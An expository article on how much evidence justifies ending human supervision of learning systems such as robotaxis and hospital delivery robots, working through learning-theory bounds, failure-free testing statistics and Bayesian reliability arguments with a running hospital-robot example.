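# Deciding when a learning system has seen enough to be granted autonomy

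## The decision to end supervision

A learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour comes at least partly from data or from trial and error, rather than entirely from rules an engineer wrote. Common examples are driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents that carry out tasks for a user. Most start in a *supervised phase*, in which a person watches the system and can step in, or in a *sandbox*, a closed or simulated setting where its mistakes should have no outside effect. *Autonomy* means acting without a person who checks each action or can correct it in time. A *release criterion* is a rule for what evidence ends the supervised or sandboxed phase.

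Car companies are making these decisions now. In November 2026, Lucid, Uber and the self-driving company Nuro began testing Gravity SUVs in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. More than 100 of the cars had driven on public roads in San Francisco and Houston since January, each with a human supervisor in the driver's seat.

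Removing the supervisor may leave the software and its faults unchanged, but the errors that the supervisor used to catch before they did any harm now affect passengers and passers-by.

Supervisors also do work that nobody logs. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that engineers usually define safety for a stated *operating domain*, the places, conditions and tasks in which the system may act. Engineers often rely on a human operator to stay inside that domain, as a pilot does by declining to fly in extreme weather. Without an operator, the system has to detect the limits of its domain, refuse jobs outside them, and respond safely when a sudden change puts it outside. Koopman and Widen list an incident in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled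 over to the side of the road with the pedestrian underneath. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make such mistakes too, but a supervisor in the seat would have had a chance to prevent the robotaxi from pulling over.

The evidence for a release decision comes from several sources and varies in strength. Good results on *training data*, the examples from which the system learned, prove little because the system can memorise them. Good results on *test data*, which developers keep out of training, are better evidence because they show how the system handles cases it has not met. However, developers who repeatedly adjust a system until it does well on one test set end up fitting it to that set as well. Recorded data also cannot show the effects of a system's errors. If a robot misjudges a recorded corridor, the people in the recording do not move out of its way, and the error does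 not put the robot in a worse position. *Supervised operation* puts the robot in a real corridor with people who can react to it, but the supervisor also affects the results.

### A hospital robot

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has made 3,000 supervised trips and injured nobody. The target is at most one injury in 100,000 trips, at 95% confidence. The maker plans a fleet of 1,000 robots, each making 100 trips a day.

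Two of Diligent Robotics' Moxi hospital robots made about 1,800 deliveries a month at Elmhurst Hospital in the Chicago area, as Medical Xpress (2022) reported. At that rate, 3,000 trips would take the pair about seven weeks. The company announced its millionth delivery in February 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* (2025), and the imagined fleet would make that many trips every ten days.

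The fleet makes 100,000 trips a day. If it exactly met its target of one injury per 100,000 trips, it would injure about one person a day, even though that rate looks tiny for one robot in one building.

### What a criterion has to fix

A release criterion is meaningless until someone has decided which failures count, how rare they must be, and how confident one must be that they are that rare.

Most people would count it as a failure when a campus delivery robot hit a pedestrian, who reported lower back pain and a four-inch cut on the arm, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Other cases are less obvious, and Koopman and Widen show that even the industry's standards differ on what counts. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also allows a loss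 to be damage to property or the environment.

A count of collisions misses some harms. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and some of the robotaxis were in the way because they had stopped to avoid a crash. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents hurt a person, but delaying a fire engine is dangerous. Similarly, an injury log would not record a delivery robot that froze in front of a resuscitation team. The hospital's 3,000 trips were free only of the problems that staff had agreed to record. In a separate paper, Koopman and Widen argue that a lower overall risk than human driving is not enough, and that an acceptable vehicle must also, among other things, avoid negligent driving and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

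A target for how rare failures must be is a limit on the *failure rate*, the probability of a harmful failure per unit of use, such as a trip, a mile or an hour. The rate leaves out how bad the failure is, so safety engineers work with *risk*, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the simplest version by multiplying them. If one death counts as much as a hundred bruises, a robot that bruises an ankle once in 100,000 trips carries the same risk as one that kills someone once in ten million trips. Few people would accept that weighting, so the hospital would need separate targets for bruises and deaths, or a scale of severity it could defend.

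Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo, the most experienced robotaxi company, reviews before a release, none of them sufficient alone. They include no numerical targets that others could copy, because they think industry and regulators must first discuss more precisely which measures to use.

Whoever decides to end supervision must also choose how sure to be. A *confidence level* describes how often a statistical procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. For a test without failures, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. The 95% describes the test, though a hospital manager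 probably takes it to mean the probability that the robot is safe. A Bayesian analysis can produce such a probability, but only if the analyst supplies a belief about the robot's failure rate from before the trips began.

Most of these calculations also treat trips as *independent draws from a fixed distribution*. This means that the mix of possible trips never changes, and that knowing how one trip went doesn't help predict the next. Zhao and colleagues use this model for cars, mile by mile, and concede that it may not hold. In the hospital, a software update or a new ward changes the mix. A freshly mopped floor makes several trips dangerous at once, and a fault that all 1,000 robots share can show up in many places on the same morning.

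### Two ways to be wrong

A criterion for ending supervision can grant autonomy to an unsafe system or withhold it from a safe one. Factory inspectors face the same two risks when they accept or reject a batch of goods based on a sample, and they call them the consumer's risk and the producer's risk.

Suppose the hospital's rule is to release the robot after 3,000 trips without an injury, and the urn model holds. A robot that injures someone once in 10,000 trips, ten times the target rate, would pass with a probability of 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. The planned fleet, if made up of such robots, would then injure about ten people a day. Under a stricter rule of 30,000 trips without an injury, the same robot would pass only about 5% of the time. But a robot exactly on target would fail the stricter rule by bad luck about 26% of the time, compared with about 3% under the 3,000-trip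 rule. A longer test that tolerates a few injuries could lower both chances of error, but the hospital would have to accept those injuries as part of the test.

The two mistakes harm different people. If the hospital releases an unsafe robot, the robot may injure patients, visitors or staff, and an injury cannot be undone. If the hospital holds back a safe one, nurses keep fetching supplies on foot and the maker loses sales, but the robot can still pass next month. An injury also produces an incident report, while nobody records the hours that a held-back robot would have saved, so the people deciding may give those hours too little weight. The balance can shift when the machine would replace an activity that already kills people, such as driving, because delay may then lead to deaths too.

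The confidence needed to end supervision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A robot that moves linen through an empty basement needs less proof than one that passes frail patients on a ward, even if both have the same record. Someone had to choose the 95% in the hospital's target, because no calculation yields it, and in doing so decided how to weigh injuries against delay.

### Why a clean supervised record can mislead

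The supervisor's job is to prevent the events that the hospital wants to count. Chen and Shladover (2024) point out in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that when a safety driver takes over in time, there is no crash and so no crash report.

Waymo has used simulation to estimate how many collisions its human operators prevented. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with trained operators in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator had taken control, they simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds without intervention. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other vehicles or people, and the simulations added 29 that the operators had apparently prevented. Five of the eight most severe events, in which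 an airbag fired or would have fired, were simulated. The actual contacts were therefore probably fewer than half of those the cars would have had without supervision. The exact ratio is uncertain because the simulations depend on Waymo's own models of how other road users would have reacted, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

Counting takeovers instead of crashes would not repair the record. In the same Waymo data, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, so nearly all the events counted would have ended without a collision. The count also leaves out some failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that data on disengagements (the industry's term for switches from automated to human control) probably under-represent faults that another part of the car made up for, or that nobody noticed because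 no crash followed. Zhao and colleagues add that a company under pressure to show few takeovers has an incentive to improve that number instead of safety.

Koopman writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to supervised driving is the person's ability to intervene effectively, and that this is hard to achieve. Better automation can make it harder. According to Zhao and colleagues, drivers who see fewer errors are likely to lose track of the situation and trust the car too much, so they become less able to catch the errors that remain. Fewer takeovers can therefore mean that the machine has improved or that the driver is watching less closely.

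Easy conditions also make a system's record look better than it would in normal use. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a paper on cars in which learned models replace hand-written driving rules, cautions that early supervised use can be skewed towards easier roads, better weather and more attentive users. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a trial on weekday mornings, along the widest corridor, with an attendant whose presence makes visitors step aside.

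Chen and Shladover's comparison of crashes per million miles in San Francisco gives a rough idea of what happens when cars drive without a supervisor. Supervised test cars from four companies had a combined rate of 15.7, almost the same as the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of 14.1, while those of Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, had 58.6 in an unpaid pilot and 63.9 in paid service. As a forecast, the combined supervised rate would have been about right for Waymo but too low by a factor of about four for Cruise. It is impossible to tell how much of that gap supervision had hidden, because the supervised rate mixes companies and systems at different stages of development, Cruise's 44 crashes came from fewer than 750,000 miles, and federal rules required companies to report even slight crashes of driverless cars.

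The log may not show how often the attendant intervened, which is the number that matters most for the hospital. If the attendant prevented even one injury, the robot's own record is one injury in 3,000, about 33 times the target rate.

Specialists give six main answers to the question of what should end supervision. Learning theorists count training examples, because their theorems can bound a system's errors on new cases from the same source. Reliability engineers want a run of failure-free operation long enough to make a high failure rate implausible. Software testers, and the automotive engineers who compile catalogues of traffic scenarios, ask how many kinds of situation the tests have covered. Many robotics and machine-learning researchers would let a system act alone if it could reliably detect when it was likely to be wrong, and then stop or call for help. Robotaxi operators and the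 regulators who license them tend to favour widening autonomy in steps, with fresh evidence at each one. Control engineers and specialists in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, rely on limits such as a speed cap or an emergency stop, which hold whatever the system has learned.

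## Enough training examples: guarantees from learning theory

Learning theorists would fix the length of the supervised phase before it begins. They compute how many examples a system must learn from, given a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level. A hospital could plan for that many trips, and good results in the first weeks would not justify ending the phase early. The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle later, but it requires no description of the building or its traffic.

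### From examples to a guarantee

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) described learning as acquiring knowledge without explicit programming, and asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. The standard that grew out of this work is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learning method meets this standard if, for any ε and δ the user picks and any source of examples, enough examples give it a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a rule with an error rate of at most ε. "Approximately" refers to the errors that remain, and "probably" to the chance, at most δ, that the examples were unrepresentative and the rule's error rate exceeds ε. Valiant's version also limits how fast the computing time may grow.

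The simplest case is a learner that picks its rule from a finite list H, which the designer fixes in advance. Suppose the learner finds a rule that made no mistake on any of m examples. Call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets a single example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The list holds at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that at least one of them gets through is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

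m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability that any bad rule still has a perfect record is at most δ, so the learner can safely choose any rule with a perfect record.

### The hospital robot's number

Suppose the robot's training chooses among 2^20 possible controllers, about a million. Then ln|H| is 13.9 and, for 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Dividing their sum by the target rate of 0.00001 gives a requirement of about 1.7 million trips without an injury. The two Elmhurst robots would take 78 years to make that many trips. The planned fleet would take 17 days, but the hospital is still deciding whether to approve it.

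If the maker instead fixes one controller and then tests it on fresh trips, |H| is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the requirement drops to about 300,000 trips. Reliability engineers calculate the same number for a test without failures.

The difference arises because training chooses a controller by its record. A single controller slightly worse than the target has about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trips without an injury. If all million candidates were that bad, about 52,000 would still have a clean record, and training would pick one of those. To keep the total risk of choosing a bad controller at 5%, each bad candidate's chance of a clean record has to fall to about one in 21 million, which takes the other 1.4 million trips.

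A maker can avoid most of this extra data requirement by keeping the 300,000 test trips out of training, but reusing those trips to choose among versions brings some of it back. If the maker tests 20 versions on the same trips and releases one with a clean record, |H| is 20 and the number of trips required doubles to about 600,000.

The derivation also needs each candidate's result on each example, but a real trip shows only how the controller in charge behaved. To learn what the other million would have done, the maker has to recreate the trip in simulation, and the guarantee then covers simulated trips rather than real ones. The derivation also requires that some candidate has a perfect record. Without one, a general-purpose inequality replaces 1/ε with 1/(2ε²), which raises the robot's requirement to 84 billion trips, although sharper inequalities for rare failures reduce that considerably.

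Most controllers have continuously adjustable settings, so the list is infinite and the formula gives no answer. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended PAC learning to such cases in the 1980s using the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, d, the largest number of examples that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. Take the rules that stop the robot whenever an obstacle is closer than some threshold distance. For any one reading, some thresholds stop the robot and others let it continue. For two different readings, no threshold stops it for the farther obstacle and lets it continue towards the nearer one. The dimension is therefore 1, despite the infinity of thresholds. In a standard form of the bound, a sufficient number of examples is

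m ≥ max[(4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε)].

For this single threshold, with the robot's ε and δ, that comes to about 16 million labelled readings. Sharper proofs reduce the number, but it still grows in proportion to d.

### Large neural networks

A network with a million weights is small by current standards. If each weight takes 32 bits of memory, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and ln|H| is about 22 million. The finite-list formula then requires 2.2 trillion trips, about 60,000 years of work for the planned fleet. Solving the same formula for the failure rate, using the robot's 3,000 clean trips, gives an upper limit of about 7,400 injuries per trip. Since the rate cannot exceed one, this limit excludes no possible rate. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*. Using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does not solve the problem, because it also tends to grow with the number of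 weights.

The bound counts every setting of the weights equally, including settings that training is unlikely to reach, so a vacuous bound is not evidence that the network will fail.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a measure of how far training has moved the system. Before seeing any data, the designer chooses a *prior* P₀, a probability distribution over controllers. Training then produces a second distribution, P, from which the robot draws the controller it uses. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this idea to robots by treating a whole environment, such as a room full of obstacles, as one example. If cost runs from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

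true cost of P ≤ training cost of P + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P concentrates on controllers that were improbable under the prior. If the prior is uniform over a finite list and training settles on one controller, the divergence is ln|H|, as in the older formula. If training ends with a distribution that is spread over many good controllers and close to the prior, the divergence can be far smaller, however many weights the controllers have. A badly chosen prior makes the bound looser, but the bound still holds.

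Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to steer among 20 to 40 cylinders using a distance sensor, on a simulated arm that used a neural network to grasp objects, and on a small drone. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 50 candidate controllers | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
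| Vehicle, 50 candidate controllers | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Vehicle, continuously adjustable controller | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Arm with neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |

These bounds are informative, and the one for the vehicle with 10,000 environments is almost exact. But a guarantee of 90.4% still allows nearly one collision in ten runs, far more than a hospital could accept. Majumdar and colleagues compute their final figures from a tighter version of the theorem. With the hospital's target and 95% confidence, that version requires about 1.1 million trips even if training causes no injuries and leaves the prior unchanged. PAC-Bayes can remove most of the penalty for having many possible controllers, but the number of trips required still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

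The guarantee covers an average over randomly drawn controllers, but Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical work may call for a single fixed controller. It holds only for environments from the same source as the training set, although they derive a looser version for limited changes to that source.

Researchers have since applied PAC-Bayes to data that break the independence assumption. A robot that learns by trial and error generates a chain of situations, each dependent on the one before. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues account for this dependence using the chain's mixing time, which is roughly how long its starting point continues to affect it. They obtain non-vacuous guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a modern trial-and-error algorithm. A review, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion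 for Robot Learning* (2026), also treats how data are generated as central to whether a guarantee is meaningful.

Other work uses the bound mainly to train better policies (a *policy* is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into actions). *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a PAC-Bayes term to the training of diffusion policies, which produce a motion by removing noise from a random one in steps. In simulation, success at a difficult tool-hanging task rose from 40% to 74%. On another task, Transport, the error in predicting noise fell by about two thirds, but success also fell, from 76% to 70%. The bound applies to noise prediction, so it doesn't guarantee success at the task. *PAC-DP* also shrinks the divergence term by a factor of at least 100,000 in these tasks, which suits training but makes the resulting number invalid as an upper limit.

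### Testing a finished policy in few trials

Testing one finished policy gives a guarantee that holds regardless of how the policy learned. In robot manipulation, a person may have to reset the scene after each trial, so researchers want to know how much a few dozen trials can establish.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. When none of the other objects on the table were red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%), from which they could guarantee a success rate of at least 64.1% at 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the guaranteed rate fell to 3.5%. Their method needs no model of the robot and gives the tightest lower bound of its kind, but the trials must be independent and run under constant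 conditions. The number of trials must also be fixed beforehand, because continuing until the results look good invalidates the bound.

A system can pass a short test without a single failure and still fail often in use. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence, and 50 trials with a rate of up to 5.8%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a way to certify policies learned by trial and error, gives about 45 episodes without a failure as enough for a 5% limit at 90% confidence, but that limit is 5,000 times higher than the hospital's.

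Repeated trials can also look like more evidence than they are. Yeganegi and colleagues report 200 successes in 200 attempts on a real robot arm, but the test covered only 20 distinct motions. They generated five motions for each of four tasks and replayed each motion ten times without feedback. They say the test was not a comprehensive benchmark. A run of 200 clean trials would bring the limit on the failure rate down to 1.5%, but if replays of the same motion nearly always end the same way, the result is closer to 20 clean trials than to 200.

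A maker needs even more trials to tell whether an update has improved its robot. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy at conventional error rates. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), describes a protocol with 50 hardware trials per task, policy and condition, and calculates that estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100. Scoring partial progress reduces the number needed. The survey cites a comparison that took 80 trials with success-or-failure scoring and 18 with a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops tests of this type that can stop early and remain statistically valid.

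Simulation can replace some real trials if researchers measure how far its results differ from real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran 60 real trials of a robot that picked up objects, simulated the same 60 set-ups, and used the differences to correct up to 700 further simulations. The range of plausible average scores narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 at 90% confidence. The method saved over a quarter of the real trials otherwise needed for that precision. In another experiment, simulated and real results had almost no correlation, and the extra simulations saved no real trials.

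A hospital robot's maker would also like a guarantee that covers the next hospital. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, treat each task or setting as one random draw and the trials within it as a second layer of sampling. They first compute a lower bound on performance in each sampled setting, then combine these into a bound on the probability that a new setting will meet the required standard. To illustrate the method, they tested a simple simulated robot in 250 settings, with 1,000 trials in each. The number of settings and trials needed depends on the standard, but not on how complicated the robot's sensors or movements are. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of hospitals would meet the standard, the maker would need to sample at least 59 hospitals, and all of them would have to pass. If the standard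 were one injury in 100,000 trips, the robot would need to make hundreds of thousands of trips in each hospital.

### When a robot can stop asking for demonstrations

All these bounds require someone to have already defined success or failure. A robot that learns from demonstrations may have to infer the definition. If a nurse steers it around a parked bed, she or he may be protecting the patient or avoiding a rough patch of floor. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) proposes a way for the robot to work out whether it has enough demonstrations.

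They represent what the demonstrator wants as a *reward function*, R\*, which scores each situation and which the robot never sees. They then measure the robot's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible policy:

regret = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random).

Each V is the total reward that a policy can expect under R\*. A regret of 0 means that the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means that it does no better than acting at random. Given demonstrations D, a threshold ε and a confidence α, the demonstrations are sufficient when

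P(regret ≤ ε | D) ≥ α.

Since R\* is hidden, the robot considers many reward functions that might explain the demonstrations. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* gives more probability to those under which the demonstrated actions were good choices. The robot draws a large sample from this distribution and, for each reward function, computes the regret its current policy would have if that function were the true one. It then finds the value below which a fraction α of these regrets lie, known in finance as the *value-at-risk*. To allow for sampling error, it uses a slightly higher value, which with 1,000 samples and α = 0.95 would be about the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. If this higher value is at or below ε, the robot stops asking.

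Trinh and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings: a grid of squares with different rewards, a road with traffic, a lunar lander, and a route past a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy, and the other stops when the policy matches a held-out set of demonstrations. In the grid and on the road, the new method almost always stopped correctly and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Waiting for an unchanging policy took slightly fewer demonstrations there but was much less accurate, because a policy can also stay the same when successive demonstrations repeat the same information. For the lander and the lava route, the new method needed far fewer demonstrations than either alternative, but its advantage in accuracy over the held-out rule was not statistically significant.

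Older bounds for learning from demonstrations require far more data. For a regret threshold of 0.1 at 95% confidence in the grid settings, Trinh and colleagues calculate that a 2004 bound by Abbeel and Ng requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and a 2007 bound by Syed and Schapire requires 3,654,126. Both numbers quadruple when the threshold halves, the same 1/ε² growth as in the robot's 84 billion trips. In a small grid, the new method's bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues attribute the older figures to loose inequalities about how often the demonstrator visits each state. Some of the reduction must also come from the new method's extra assumptions about how demonstrators choose their actions and which reward functions are plausible beforehand.

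They then recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach the simulated robot in the grid and on the road, without telling them which stopping rule was in use. With a threshold of 0.3, the new method needed demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, against 45% and 64% for the alternatives, and in 25% of the road's states, against 69% and 60%. These differences were statistically significant. Participants also gave its policies the highest average ratings, 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, but with so few people the differences in ratings were not significant. In the grid, 14% of the participants' demonstrations were suboptimal, as were 8% on the road. In separate simulations, the method wrongly stopped less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about a fifth of demonstrations were suboptimal.

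The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot and the demonstrator share, that the robot can translate what it sees into its own states and actions, and that it can find a good policy for any reward function it considers. It also assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Its bound accounts only for uncertainty about the weights, which define the goal. The robot evaluates all the sampled reward functions in the same model of its surroundings.

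In the hospital, the robot might become 95% confident that staff want it to give way to beds even though its braking model is wrong for wet floors. It would compute every sampled regret with the same braking error, so the value-at-risk could be close to zero even when the robot is about to slide into a patient. More demonstrations on dry floors would make it more certain of what staff want, but they wouldn't correct its braking model for wet floors. If the features left out trailing drip lines, no sampled reward function could penalise the robot for catching one.

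## Enough failure-free operation: statistical proof from testing

Reliability engineers judge a finished system by freezing its design, running it under conditions like those of its future use, and counting the failures. They don't need to know how the robot learned or what its braking model assumes. If the model is wrong for wet floors, the error will show up as injuries in a test that includes enough wet floors.

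### What a clean record proves

Let p be the robot's failure rate per trip. If trips are independent, the probability of n trips without an injury is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need a test that a robot with rate p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms gives n ≥ 3.0/p. Equivalently, n trips without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

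The hospital robot's 3,000 clean trips therefore show only that it injures someone on fewer than about 1 trip in 1,000. That limit is 100 times the target, and a fleet at the limit would injure about 100 people a day. To support the target, the robot needs 300,000 clean trips, the same number as in the learning theorists' formula for a single fixed controller. The two Elmhurst robots would take 14 years to make that many trips. The robot ten times worse than the target would pass the 3,000-trip test 74% of the time, but it has only about one chance in ten trillion of passing the 300,000-trip test.

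Carmakers use the same formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how it is used in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. The standard converts an acceptable rate of harm into a test distance, but it does not set the level of confidence the manufacturer must reach. For the hospital robot, 99% confidence would take about 460,000 failure-free trips, while 50% confidence would take about 69,000.

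The formula also holds only if the trips are independent. If they came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, 300,000 trips would count as only 30,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be ten times higher. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

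### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

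A real fleet would probably kill someone over such distances, even if it drove somewhat better than people do. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how many miles it would take to show an improvement when some deaths occur. If r₀ is the human rate and r₁ the lower rate of the cars, the distance is

n = r₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (r₀ − r₁)]².

The number 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the test requires about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Accepting a 50% chance of detection reduces the distance to 5 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, smaller improvements take far longer to prove, and a 5% improvement would need 215 billion miles. The equivalent test for a hospital robot 20% better than its target would take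 about 12 million trips, during which the robot would injure about 100 people.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that some software has to be so reliable that no feasible test could demonstrate it. A critical aircraft system, for example, may have to fail no more than once in a billion hours, a requirement engineers call *ultra-high reliability*. By the zero-failure formula, proving this takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Engineers could instead install two independent systems and multiply their failure rates. But the multiplication is valid only if the systems don't tend to fail together, and Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish this independence either.

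Littlewood and Strigini also point out that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For the hospital robot, this means about an even chance of another 3,000 failure-free trips, which the planned fleet would make in 43 minutes.

Critics of the RAND study object that it concentrates on deaths, the rarest outcome. They argue that a car that seldom hits anything is probably also less likely to kill someone, and that injuries and crashes are common enough to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's own figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury could show that autonomous cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash could show the same for crashes.

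Betschinske and colleagues describe how to make this argument exact by treating the rate of harm as the rate of a more frequent event multiplied by the share of those events that lead to harm. Suppose at most one in 100 of the hospital robot's collisions with people causes an injury. The target of one injury in 100,000 trips then allows one collision in 1,000 trips, and 3,000 trips without a collision would be enough to show that the robot meets that limit.

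The hospital would still have to show that at most one collision in 100 causes an injury, which at 95% confidence takes about 300 collisions without one. A robot that has never hit anyone can't provide that data. Older robots might, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that the share of collisions causing injury can depend on the system, and that no established method exists for adjusting it. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it made the collision much worse, in a way that records of human drivers would hardly have predicted. Also, if the collision rate and the injury share are each estimated with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence in their product is only 90%.

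### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers have usually simulated a car before it reaches a public road, and they may have verified a simple emergency-braking system that does not depend on machine learning. Zhao and colleagues object that the RAND calculation doesn't account for what they learned from this work.

Bayesian statistics can include it in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that the analyst updates with the test results. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every range of rates, and nobody has evidence that detailed, so analysts often choose a convenient curve instead. When a test produces few or no failures, that choice strongly affects the answer. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the hospital robot needs about 300,000 clean trips, the same as under the zero-failure formula. With the Jeffreys prior,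 another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, it needs about 192,000.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less prior information. The assessors state only their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p they have to prove. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is within p.

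For a test without failures, this worst-case prior has only two points. It places the probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It places the rest just above p, because among unacceptable systems those are the likeliest to produce a clean record. After n clean trips or miles, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem, with a goal of one-hundredth of human drivers' death rate. Assessors who were 90% confident beforehand that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Assessors who were 10% confident would need 476 million, more than the 275 million in the RAND study.

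The same formula works for the hospital robot, with a goal of one injury in ten million trips.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence in the target | Confidence in the target after 3,000 clean trips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 | 10.3% |
| 50% | 297,000 | 50.7% |
| 90% | 75,000 | 90.3% |

In every row, the 3,000 trips barely change the assessors' confidence. Those who start at 95% need no trips. The method makes the argument's reliance on a prior explicit, but most of the proof must then come from the evidence for that prior.

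That evidence could come from the history of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of those verified in a similar way turned out to be as safe as their makers had hoped, then lowering the figure to be cautious. This may be possible for a simple emergency stop, but it is much harder for a large neural network, which has few comparable predecessors with long records. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard way to turn experience with earlier vehicles into a prior without adding unmeasurable uncertainties, and they recommend a flat prior until one exists. The goal also limits what testing can prove. If assessors have stated a belief only about one injury in ten million trips, no number of injury-free trips can support a stricter claim.

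The worst-case prior depends on the question. A hospital manager may care less about the failure rate than about whether the fleet will get through its first day. Salako and Muhammad derived the worst-case probability that a system will complete a given number of future tasks without failing. For a robot with 3,000 clean trips and 90% prior confidence that it meets the goal, their result gives the fleet at least a 90% chance of getting through its first day without an injury, and at least a 67% chance of getting through its first month. With a flat prior and the same record, the chance for the first day would be 3%.

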